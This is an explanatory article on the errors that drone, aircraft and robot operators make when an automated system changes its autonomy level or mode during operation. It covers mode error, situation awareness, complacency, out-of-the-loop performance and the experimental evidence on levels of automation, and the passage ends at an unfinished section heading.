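# Operator errors when the autonomy level of a system changes during operation

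## What does it mean for a system's autonomy level to change during operation?

Partway through a task, many drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and automated cars change how much of the work they do themselves. This changes the operator's job, but operators often carry on as if nothing had happened or take control too late. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for about half a century, mostly in aviation and more recently in cars.

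A drone that surveys farmland is a simple example. The operator draws a flight path on a map and uploads it, and the drone flies the path and takes photographs without further help. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, calls this Mission mode. When the battery runs low, the drone switches to Return mode, in which it climbs to a safe altitude, flies home or to another safe place, and lands. On command, it stops and hovers in Hold mode. The operator can also fly it by hand in Position mode, using two sticks. When the operator lets go, the drone brakes and stays in place, even against the wind.

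Each of these is a *mode*, a state of the system with its own behaviour and its own response to the operator's inputs. If a pilot lets go of the sticks in Position mode, the drone stops. In Altitude mode it keeps its height but drifts with the wind, in Stabilized mode it drifts and may also lose height, and in Altitude Cruise mode it stays tilted and keeps flying. Because the same input has different effects in different modes, an operator can make a *mode error*, which is an action (or a failure to act) that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

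The *autonomy level* is how much of a task the system does without a person, from manual control to acting alone. A *transition* is a change of autonomy level during operation, in either direction, and a *takeover* is a transition that gives control to the person. A transition is one kind of mode change, but some mode changes leave the autonomy level the same. For example, switching from Position to Position Slow only adds a speed limit.

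That person is the *supervisor*, or operator, who monitors the system, on board or remotely, and may instruct it or take control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that give people "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The survey pilot has such a job while the mission runs normally.

Even a deliberate takeover depends on how the pilot handles the sticks. According to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, moving the sticks during a mission puts the drone into Position mode only if the pilot moves them fast enough, which by default means half the stick's travel in about half a second. Holding a stick to one side does nothing. Stick position also matters when the pilot switches modes, because a position that had no effect in one mode becomes a command in the next. The same page warns that a drone will crash if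 the throttle stick is at zero when the pilot switches to a hand-flown mode, and *Flight Part 1*, a handbook from the drone maker Freefly, tells pilots to centre the sticks before every switch.

### Scales of autonomy

The scale that researchers cite most comes from a report on remotely controlled submersibles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels. In the wording that later work mostly uses, they run as follows:

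1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
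9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The survey drone operates at several of these levels, depending on its settings. A *failsafe* is an automatic reaction to a fault or a danger. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that most failsafes first make the drone hover for a set number of seconds so that the pilot can notice and override, which matches level 6. The pilot has to override from the mode switch or the ground station, because moving the sticks has no effect during this pause. The developers intend one optional setting for people who run several drones from one station. With this setting, a drone that loses its hand controller's signal in hand flight switches to Hold with no alarm, as if the pilot had ordered it. That is closer to level 8, because the pilot has to check to find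 out about the change.

Other fields divide the range of autonomy differently. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, reproduces a six-level scale for uncrewed ships. At the "Delegated" level, the ship announces its planned action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time, while at the "Autonomous" level it acts without notifying anyone. A ship may use several levels on a single voyage, and the levels do not necessarily form a hierarchy. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving features into six levels by who drives, who watches the road and who must respond when the feature reaches its limits. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout, at Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request, and from Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe state.

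A single scale from manual to autonomous doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. At a workshop on drones in civil airspace, one participant complained that moving a slider back and forth was "really oversimplifying things a lot" (National Academies, *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, 2018). Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the best-known refinement, divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

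The low-battery return shows why this helps. The autopilot measures the charge and the current (gathering). It estimates how long the battery will last and how long the trip home would take, including the climb, descent and landing (analysing). With the setting that PX4 recommends, it turns back when the remaining time falls to the time needed (deciding) and flies the route (acting). With most of the other settings, it only displays a warning that advises a return, so gathering and analysing are still automatic, but the pilot decides and acts. Both drones could be called "highly autonomous" for most of the flight, but that label would not distinguish them when the battery runs low. The automatic analysis can also be missing without any sign of it. An autopilot that takes its own battery measurements cannot estimate the remaining time unless someone has entered the battery's capacity. Without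 that estimate, it neither turns back early nor displays the warning, and only a simpler check on the charge level remains.

### What starts a transition, and which way it goes

A transition can start with the person, the system's own monitoring or plan, a fault or lost link, or an event in the environment. Any of these can shift work towards the machine or the person. The table gives a drone example of each, though several happen only if the owner has chosen the relevant setting.

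| What starts it | Towards the machine | Towards the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The pilot switches from hand flying to Mission | The pilot moves the sticks and the drone leaves Mission for Position |
| The system | The battery reaches its threshold during hand flying and the drone flies home | The mission ends and the drone hovers until the pilot gives it something to do |
| A fault or lost link | The hand controller's signal fails and the drone holds or returns | Satellite positioning fails during hand flying and the pilot must correct for drift |
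| The environment | The pilot crosses a geofence (a virtual boundary) and the drone turns home | The wind passes a limit during a mission and the drone hovers, leaving the next decision to the pilot |

The same fault can lower or raise the autonomy level. If the drone loses its position estimate while the pilot is flying in Position mode, PX4 drops to Altitude mode, or to Stabilized if it has no height estimate either. The pilot then has more to do, and the sticks work differently. If the drone loses its position estimate during a mission, the autopilot tries to return, then to land, and as a last resort just descends. To predict a fault's effect, a supervisor therefore has to know which mode the drone is in when the fault occurs.

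A transition is *voluntary* if the person starts or approves it and *forced* if the system carries it out without the person's consent. The distinction is slightly less clear during the few seconds of hovering before a failsafe acts, since a pilot who does nothing may have agreed or may not have noticed. Automated cars often issue a *takeover request*, an advance signal that the driver must take control. If nobody responds, the system performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre* by itself. A car stops, while a drone hovers, lands or goes home.

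### Who decides when the level changes

Designs also differ in who may start a transition. In *adaptable automation* the person decides when the autonomy level changes, in *adaptive automation* the system decides, and in a *mixed-initiative* design either may decide. The survey drone is adaptable when the pilot picks the modes and adaptive when it flies home on its own because the battery is low, so as a whole it is mixed-initiative, like most drones in use.

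In research on adaptive automation, the trigger for a change in autonomy level is usually more complex than a battery threshold, and is often the operator's condition. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a short history of the field, covers the origins of adaptive automation together with methods for classifying the operator's "functional state", roughly how loaded or alert the person is. Roboticists use the broader term *variable autonomy*. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a robot's ability to shift decisions and control between operator and machine in response to context, workload, mission phase or the robot's own condition.

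An operator can have the authority to start a transition without knowing all its effects. Under the *Battery Failsafe* rule in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, a pilot can cancel a low-battery return by switching modes. The failsafe will then not trigger again unless the owner has set up a second layer. The pilot is now responsible for monitoring the battery as well as flying, perhaps without realising it.

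### What the supervisor has to know

*Situation awareness* is the usual term for a supervisor's grasp of events. Most of the field follows human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The survey pilot perceives that the drone has turned, understands that it turned because the battery is low, and projects that it will climb before heading home, which matters if there is a power line overhead. *Mode awareness* is the part of situation awareness that concerns the system itself. It means knowing which mode is active, what that mode does, and what will end it.

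Distance makes all three levels harder. At the National Academies workshop, Endsley listed the reasons for drones: the cameras give a narrow, poor picture and often do not point where the aircraft is going, and operators have trouble working out where the aircraft is and which way it faces.

To measure situation awareness, experimenters commonly stop a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the screens, and ask questions at all three levels, such as how high the drone is, why it slowed down, and where it will be in a minute. Then the task resumes, and the experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's record. This gives them answers that are right or wrong, instead of the participant's own opinion of how well they were following events. But the method tests memory, so a supervisor who never memorises the altitude because the display always shows it will score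 badly, even though they might have coped perfectly well. Questions about the mode may also lead participants to watch the mode indicator more closely for the rest of the session than they would at work.

### Components that learn from data

The triggers described so far come from written rules, and a pilot could in principle read them all. The behaviour of components that learn from data, such as image recognisers and language models, depends on their training examples, and nobody can list in advance every scene in which they will fail. Erdogan and colleagues built a system in which a language model plans how two robot arms should take apart a car battery, after an image detector has located the parts. Because language models sometimes name objects that are not there, they added a fixed rule that rejects any part missing from the detector's output. The rule addresses this known failure but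 does not detect whether the detector itself has missed a screw.

Conventional automation has a milder form of the same problem. Bill Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration pointed out at the National Academies workshop that whether automation is about to fail often depends on external conditions, such as ice on the road, that it may be unable to assess.

A software update can also change the limits. In an older version of PX4's manual, *Mission Mode*, the survey drone returns control to the pilot based on how far the stick moves, but in the current version it does so based on how fast the stick moves. A pilot who learned to take over with a slow, firm push could find that this no longer works. Because this change was in ordinary code, the developers could write it down. When developers retrain a learned component, the boundary between what it handles and what it gets wrong can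 shift in places they have not tested, leaving them no changed rule to tell the supervisor about.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from studies of airline pilots and car drivers, with a smaller body of work on people who supervise robots and drones. An airline pilot has trained for the aircraft type, sits in it, feels it move and has a colleague in the next seat. A driver has had no comparable training and may have only seconds to react. A remote supervisor sees the vehicle through a camera, often with a delay, and may have several vehicles to watch. Remote operators may therefore miss a change more easily than studies of pilots suggest, but they may also have more time to respond than studies of drivers suggest if the vehicle is a drone that can hover and wait.

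Findings about one type of uncrewed vehicle do not always apply to another. Lynch and colleagues studied a drone accident for lessons about uncrewed ships and thought the comparison worthwhile, but they list reasons for caution. Ships move more slowly, so decisions are less urgent, but their inertia means that operators must decide earlier. Ships also manoeuvre in two dimensions instead of three. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that some civilian knowledge applies to military use with little change, for instance from searching for disaster survivors to surveillance. They argue that other knowledge does not carry over, because weak or intermittent signals, harsh conditions and the stress of combat alter both the robot's performance and the operator's.

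## Which errors do supervisors make when the level changes?

Supervisors go wrong at a transition in at least seven ways, and a single incident often includes more than one of them.

The classic error is acting as if the system were in a different mode. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a case in which a drone pilot had not properly left automatic mode before adding throttle to taxi back to the hangar, which triggered the "abort landing" function and full throttle.

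Supervisors also fail to act because they think the system is handling the problem. Suppose the survey drone has always turned for home in good time when its battery ran low. The autopilot needs the battery's capacity to do this, but nobody re-enters it after a repair, so the pilot waits for an early return that doesn't come.

Supervisors miss some transitions and start others by accident. ATSB's *Uncommanded TOGA mode activation* describes an aircraft whose go-around mode, meant for climbing away from an abandoned landing, came on for no known reason. The captain saw it on the display only after landing. DroneXL's *Pilot presses wrong button and crashes $85,000 police drone* (2021) describes a British police pilot who switched off the drone's engines when he meant to dismiss an error message.

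A pilot can also take over deliberately but with the controls in the wrong position. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the pilot of a Malloy T150 drone lost control in 2023 because he switched back to a manual mode with the throttle low.

Sometimes a transition leaves a gap in which neither the operator nor the system is in control. If the survey drone drops from Position to Altitude mode, a pilot who lets go of the sticks to look at a map may expect it to hold its position, but it drifts with the wind. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone fleets, warns of a similar gap in awareness during the change, when neither the person nor the AI has a full picture.

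The last error is intervening when nothing is wrong. A return to home begins with a climb to clear obstacles, and a pilot who expects the drone to come straight back may cancel the return when it climbs. But stopping the climb is sometimes right. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), a British collection of incident reports, includes a report of a drone that apparently began a return to home and climbed into overhead power lines. The pilot has to know that the climb is normal and what is above the drone.

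*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, names mode error and being out of the loop as two key failures at control transitions. It describes mode error as the system behaving contrary to the operator's expectations. This is broader than the usual definition, since it would also cover a drone that behaves unexpectedly because of a broken motor, even if nobody has confused its modes.

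### Sarter and Woods's studies of airline pilots

Accident reports describe single cases. The best early source for a more systematic picture is Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a study of how Boeing 737-300 pilots work with the flight management system, the computer that can fly the aircraft along a planned path.

A pilot can use this system at several autonomy levels. At the highest level, the pilot types a route with altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit and engages modes that follow it. At an intermediate level, the pilot sets a single target, such as a heading or altitude, on a separate panel and engages a mode that reaches and holds it. Abbreviations on the flight display show which modes are active.

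Sarter and Woods began by sending questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among those with under 1,200 hours of line flying, 79% reported being surprised, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are less useful than the incidents the pilots described.

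Many of these incidents concerned automatic descents. In nine reports, for example, the aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have started to descend. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The most common was a switch out of Vertical Speed mode, in which the aircraft holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate is too steep to keep a safe airspeed, the system switches to Level Change mode, and the rate can change sharply without any action by the crew.

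Sarter watched ten crews of experienced pilots during 15 simulator sessions as they trained to move to the 737-300. Most of their difficulties with the basics, such as entering data in the right format, disappeared after the first three of the six training scenarios. Later, the pilots struggled with how the parts of the system worked together. For example, when the aircraft levelled off, it automatically switched to a mode that held its altitude, and pilots had to remember to engage a climb mode again before it would go any higher.

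In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 or similar aircraft on airline routes, and six were about to finish training for it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from the first two studies and tested the pilots with both tasks and questions.

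| Test | Method | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | Question | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | Question | 15 missed at least one |
| Say when go-around mode becomes available | Question | 15 could not give the altitude |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | Question | 7 knew no method, and another 7 mixed methods that work with methods that don't |
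| Set up an automatic approach | Task | 8 engaged the mode without first dialling in a lower altitude, so the descent did not start |
| Enter new targets and have the aircraft follow them | Task | 7 forgot at least once to engage the mode that would do so |

In an aborted takeoff, for example, the effect of pulling back the throttle levers depends on the system's state. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, the pilot can set the levers by hand without disconnecting it. Even one of the four pilots who gave the right answer thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

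The forgotten modes in the last row of the table are cases where pilots typed or dialled in where the aircraft should go but did not engage a mode to take it there. Five of the six trainees made this mistake, nine times in all, while two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. On most other tests, the two groups did not differ much.

Some pilots also took several minutes to notice a fault, although they were looking directly at the display that showed it. During the final approach, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down, and the related symbols disappeared from the flight display.

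These results don't show how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights. Sarter and Woods designed the flight to provoke known difficulties, and fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Many of the failures were wrong answers to questions asked at a quiet moment. A pilot who gives an incomplete answer might still do the right thing when the levers start to move, though a real aborted takeoff leaves much less time to think.

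### Moving between intermediate levels

Sarter and Woods concluded from the survey and the training sessions that the trouble came mainly from moving up and down between the intermediate levels of automation, rather than from a person taking over from the machine. Discussions of automation often focus on that takeover.

Suppose an airliner is following a programmed descent when air traffic control tells the crew to level off. The pilot dials the new altitude into the panel and engages a mode to hold it, which lowers the autonomy level from programmed to intermediate. When the controller clears the crew to continue, the pilot engages the programmed descent again. The autopilot stays on throughout, but its task changes twice. Pilots in the survey said they were unsure whether re-engaging the program would resume the planned descent. There are now two sets of targets, one in the keyboard unit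 and one on the panel, and the panel can override the program. For instance, the programmed descent does not begin unless the altitude on the panel is lower than the current one.

These changes tend to come during climbs and descents, when the crew is already busy. Experienced pilots often coped by choosing a simpler level. Of the 14 in the simulator, 13 preferred the panel to the keyboard for one task soon after takeoff, because the panel was quicker and let them keep their heads up. Five of the six trainees chose the keyboard. But for an unplanned descent from cruising altitude, where they had more time, most of the experienced pilots used the higher level and reprogrammed the path, partly because switching to another mode would have made the active targets harder to track.

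The studies' methods probably favoured this conclusion somewhat, because the questionnaire asked about the flight management system and the simulator study involved almost no hand flying. The results show that partial changes cause plenty of trouble in a highly automated cockpit, but not that taking over by hand is easy. The finding matters for drones because a change from Position to Altitude mode is also partial. The pilot still flies with the same sticks, and the autopilot still handles part of the task, though less than before.

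### Extending the idea of mode error

Researchers first developed the idea of mode error for simple devices such as word processors. These devices change mode only when the user switches it and do nothing until the user acts, so the error is always a wrong action. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book on accidents in complex systems, gives the example of the 1992 plane crash near Strasbourg, where the pilot appears to have entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the automation was in a mode that treated it as 3,300 feet per minute.

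The pilot pressed the keys he meant to press, but the mode determined what those keys did, so the error lay partly in his understanding of the situation. The book therefore questions the older view that such errors are mere slips, like pressing the wrong key.

Sarter and Woods (1995) argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the older idea of mode error no longer covered the problems with highly automated systems. These systems can change mode without a command when the aircraft reaches a target or a protection function activates. The effect of a command can also depend on conditions the operator has not noticed. In the Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990, selecting a lower altitude could put the engines at idle if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target.

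They also extended the idea of mode error to errors of omission. A pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing, because an aircraft in the wrong mode keeps flying, whereas a word processor in the wrong mode does no harm until somebody types. The consequences may also take a long time to appear. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By that point they may have little time to recover.

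### A worked example: the pause button

A sequence of reasonable steps can lead to a serious error, as in an invented version of the survey drone. Its pause button makes the drone hover in MISSION, but in RETURN the same button cancels the return and resumes the mission. The drone switches from MISSION to RETURN when the battery runs low, without signaling the change.

The table follows two things at once: the drone's actual state and what the operator believes it to be.

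| Event | Drone's state | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The survey runs normally | MISSION | MISSION |
| The battery runs low and the drone silently switches mode | RETURN | MISSION |
| The operator presses pause to make the drone hover | MISSION | HOVER |

The first mismatch does no harm by itself because the drone is flying home. The button press makes things worse because the operator now believes the drone is hovering, when it is continuing its survey on a low battery. If its failsafe works like ArduPilot's, the low battery may not trigger another return.

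Pressing pause would have been the right action if the drone had been in MISSION, as the operator believed.

If the operator sees that the drone is still moving and presses pause again, this time it hovers, because it is now in MISSION. The operator's belief about the drone's state is correct again, but the operator may conclude that the button sometimes needs two presses, and still doesn't know that the drone had been trying to come home.

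With a good display, RETURN appears in large letters with a sound when the battery runs low, and the operator notices and correctly believes that the drone is in RETURN. Somebody is standing at the landing spot, so the operator presses pause to make the drone wait, thinking that the button always means "hover". The drone switches to MISSION while the operator believes it is in HOVER, which is the same dangerous mismatch as before.

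In the first version, the operator did not know which state the system was in. In the second, the operator knew the state but not what the button does in that state. A display of the current mode can correct the first error but cannot prevent the second. It does give the operator a chance to catch the second error afterwards, because the display now reads MISSION when the operator expects HOVER.

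Preventing the second error requires training or a redesigned button. Trained operators must remember, under pressure, a rule they rarely need. If the button makes the drone hover in every mode, operators have no special rule to remember, and pressing it has the intended effect even when they have missed the change. But an operator who doesn't know about the battery may leave the drone hovering until it runs out of power, so operators still need the display even with the redesigned button.

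### Not knowing the state and not knowing the rule

Real operators have both problems. Understanding a mode takes more than knowing its name. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a set of guidelines for designers, lists what an operator needs to know: the mode's goals and priorities, how the system turns inputs into outputs in that mode, and when the system will switch to another.

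More than two decades after Sarter and Woods's simulator study, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' understanding of automation in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They asked airline pilots to explain written descriptions of normal automation behaviour that had surprised a crew. Of 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. In one of the five scenarios, an aircraft is climbing and has begun to capture its target altitude, which the display shows with a flashing abbreviation. Air traffic control then assigns an altitude below the aircraft's current altitude. The pilot dials it in, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off because the capture mode does not respond to the new input.

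The display shows the mode in this scenario, so a pilot who cannot explain the climb does not know the rule. Of the 89 pilots who received the scenario, 37 gave no acceptable explanation. Across the five scenarios, the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable ranged from 83%, for a turn that pilots could compare with hand flying, to 21%, for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits. Flight experience did not predict who did well. The questionnaire measured only explanations, so some of these pilots might have handled the aircraft correctly without being able to explain its behavior.

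The T150 accident may be a case of the same problem in a drone. According to sUAS News' *UAS Malloy Aeronautics T150, Loss of control during flight mode changes* (2024), a colleague at the ground station told the pilot that the drone had entered its return mode, so the pilot knew the mode before he switched back to manual with the throttle low. He may not have known what the low throttle would do after the switch, or he may have known but not thought of it in the few seconds he had.

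In Sarter and Woods' simulator study, three of the pilots who forgot to disconnect the automatic throttle during an aborted takeoff realised their mistake as soon as someone asked whether they would disconnect it. They had learned the rule but failed to use it, so telling them the rule again would probably not have helped.

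## Why do trained people lose track of what the system is doing?

Most operators who make these errors are trained, and many have years of experience. The errors come largely from the job that automation leaves them, which is to watch a system that rarely needs help and step in when it does. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever a machine can do and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including taking over when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that only someone already controlling the process could do this job properly.

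She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and argued from earlier studies instead of running an experiment. Later researchers tested parts of her argument. Within a single flight, an operator's attention can drift and their understanding of events can become incomplete. Over longer periods, operators forget how rarely used modes work and become less skilled at manual control.

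### Attention moves elsewhere

Bainbridge, citing laboratory work from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

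Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied complacency, which means checking automation too little because it seems to be working, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four half-hour sessions at a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the alternating group.

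When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability, so they were evidently able to watch the gauges for half an hour. Reliability made a difference only when they had other work to do, which suggests that they were directing their attention where it seemed to be needed. This is sensible until the automation misses something. A survey pilot who also has to talk to the landowner and look out for walkers has the same reason to stop checking the battery estimate.

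The experiment suggests that a long period of unchanging system behaviour leaves people poorly prepared to notice a change. It compared steady with varying reliability, so it does not show that people pay least attention to the most reliable system.

Automation can also hide a developing fault from a watchful operator. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller corrects for the fault, so the trend may not become visible until the controller can no longer compensate. For example, an autopilot that corrects for a weakening motor may keep a drone level and on course until it has no spare thrust left. Until then, a pilot who checks the flight path every few seconds would see nothing wrong. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor its own unusual movements and to fail obviously.

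### Watching gives a poorer picture than controlling

Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and provisional decisions, more than a list of current readings. An operator who has only been watching and must act at once has far fewer predictions and decisions to work from.

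A person who has been monitoring a system instead of controlling it is slower or worse at stepping in. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, at five levels of automation. Participants decided alone at the lowest level, and the program decided everything at the highest. At the three levels in between, the program advised, acted with the participant's consent, or acted unless the participant objected.

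The program then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The loss was mainly in comprehension, as people under full automation could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less well what those facts meant for the decision.

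Endsley and Kiris considered causes including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received, but judged the shift from active to passive processing the most likely. If that is right, making operators look at the display more often would only partly help. Two survey pilots could watch the same battery figure for equally long, but the one who has been flying the drone by hand into the wind has felt how hard it is working and will have a better idea of whether it can get home.

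### Rare modes and unused skills

People recall best what they use often, so operators' knowledge of a rarely used mode fades. Bainbridge compared such operators to people who passed an examination in a subject and haven't thought about it since. She also argued that working knowledge of a process develops only when operators apply it and see the results. Operators taught only in a classroom will probably not understand much of what they are taught, because they have no practical framework to fit it into.

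This would help explain why the airline pilots whom Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe questioned did better on a turn that resembled hand flying than on a programmed descent. A drone pilot may go a season without losing satellite positioning. When it does happen, the pilot has to remember that the drone no longer brakes when the sticks are released, a rule they may not have needed since training.

Manual skill needs practice too, particularly in judging how large an input to make and when. In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced plant operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. She argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may become inexperienced again. If the process then responds oddly, the operator finds it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault or their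 own clumsy input.

Operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though their own skill has declined. Bainbridge gave no figures for how quickly skill declines, and the comparison between experienced and inexperienced operators does not measure decline directly. She worried that automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Many drone pilots are already in this situation, because they learned on aircraft that hold their own position and may never have practiced much without that help.

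### Does more automation make failures worse?

These mechanisms suggest that more automation should help operators while it works but hurt them when it stops. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) noted in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that researchers commonly recommended a medium degree of automation because of this trade-off, but that few studies had tested the idea systematically and their results were mixed.

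Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked designs by degree of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of a given function or takes on a later one, such as deciding as well as analysing. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved clearly and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined, and operators performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

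The losses were most likely to appear where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the survey drone, this is the change from a setting that only warns of a low battery to one that turns the drone back. A pilot who only gets warnings has to decide each time whether to turn back, and so keeps some practice that would be lost if the drone always did it automatically.

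Experiments differ on which parts of a task operators most need to keep doing. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a simulated control task at various autonomy levels and made the automation fail several times. Participants recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions. When it had been choosing among options, they reported lower workload and had higher situation awareness. This suggests that operators most need to keep carrying out the actions themselves, at least in that task.

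Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that the predicted pattern did not appear when they tested professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. They concluded that designers of complex workplaces should be wary of guidance drawn from simple laboratory tasks.

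Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied the same year with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected to the kind of automation used and to how the study measured situation awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, which is half of the claimed trade-off. They also thought the study might have had too little data to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

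The reply is persuasive about the nuclear study, whose failure to find an effect is weak evidence against one because the test might have missed it. Jamieson and Skraaning still have a good point about the other 18 experiments, since a short laboratory task cannot show how far professional training, written procedures and colleagues make up for the loss. A nuclear control room has all of these, but someone supervising a drone alone from the edge of a field may have none, so the laboratory results could well be the better guide in that case.

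### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people supervised a simulated military convoy made up of a drone, a ground robot and a crewed vehicle in which the participant was supposed to be riding. They had to keep the vehicles properly spaced, change the route when roads were blocked or threats appeared, and watch several camera views for armed people.

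A software agent called RoboLeader gave no help at the lowest autonomy level. At the middle level it kept the spacing. At the highest it also suggested new routes and switched to them if the participant approved. Wright and colleagues called this level "fully autonomous", although for routes it matches only level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Each participant completed one scenario of about half an hour at each level.

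*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) used four levels of autonomy and a different task. It analysed results from 41 people, more than half of whom had no drone experience. Each participant supervised four simulated surveillance drones that photographed soldiers and other objects, each of which had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the manual level, the participant chose every label. At the advice level, the drone suggested a label, and at the consent level, it filled one in for the participant to confirm. At the level the researchers called "veto", the drone filed its own label, and the participant could go back and change it. Each mission lasted five minutes.

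The table gives the main results. Both studies measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that participants fill in after a task.

| Task and autonomy level | Targets correct | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy, manual | 54.6% | 69.1 |
| Convoy, agent keeps spacing | 65.3% | 55.2 |
| Convoy, agent also plans routes | 63.5% | 47.5 |
| Surveillance, manual | 84.3% | 61.2 |
| Surveillance, advice | 85.0% | 60.8 |
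| Surveillance, consent | 89.1% | 54.0 |
| Surveillance, veto | 88.5% | 52.6 |

In both tasks, automation helped up to a point, after which workload kept falling but accuracy stopped improving. The convoy figures partly reflect how much work participants had, because those at the manual level had to manage spacing while searching for targets. The convoy participants' situation awareness did not differ reliably between levels of automation.

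The surveillance study comes closer to testing what happens when automation makes mistakes. In every mission the drones missed two targets, and at all levels except manual they also mislabelled two. Rebensky and colleagues found that participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level. Participants also spotted fewer of the missed targets at that level than at any other, including manual. This is hard to see in the overall accuracy figure, because the drones labelled most targets correctly without help.

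Rebensky and colleagues attributed the result to complacency, but the screen layout may also have contributed. At the consent level participants had to open each picture to confirm its label, while at the veto level the pictures went straight to a list of solved cases and nobody had to look at them. Even a person who trusted the drones equally at both levels would therefore have come across fewer of their mistakes at the veto level.

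### Differences between people

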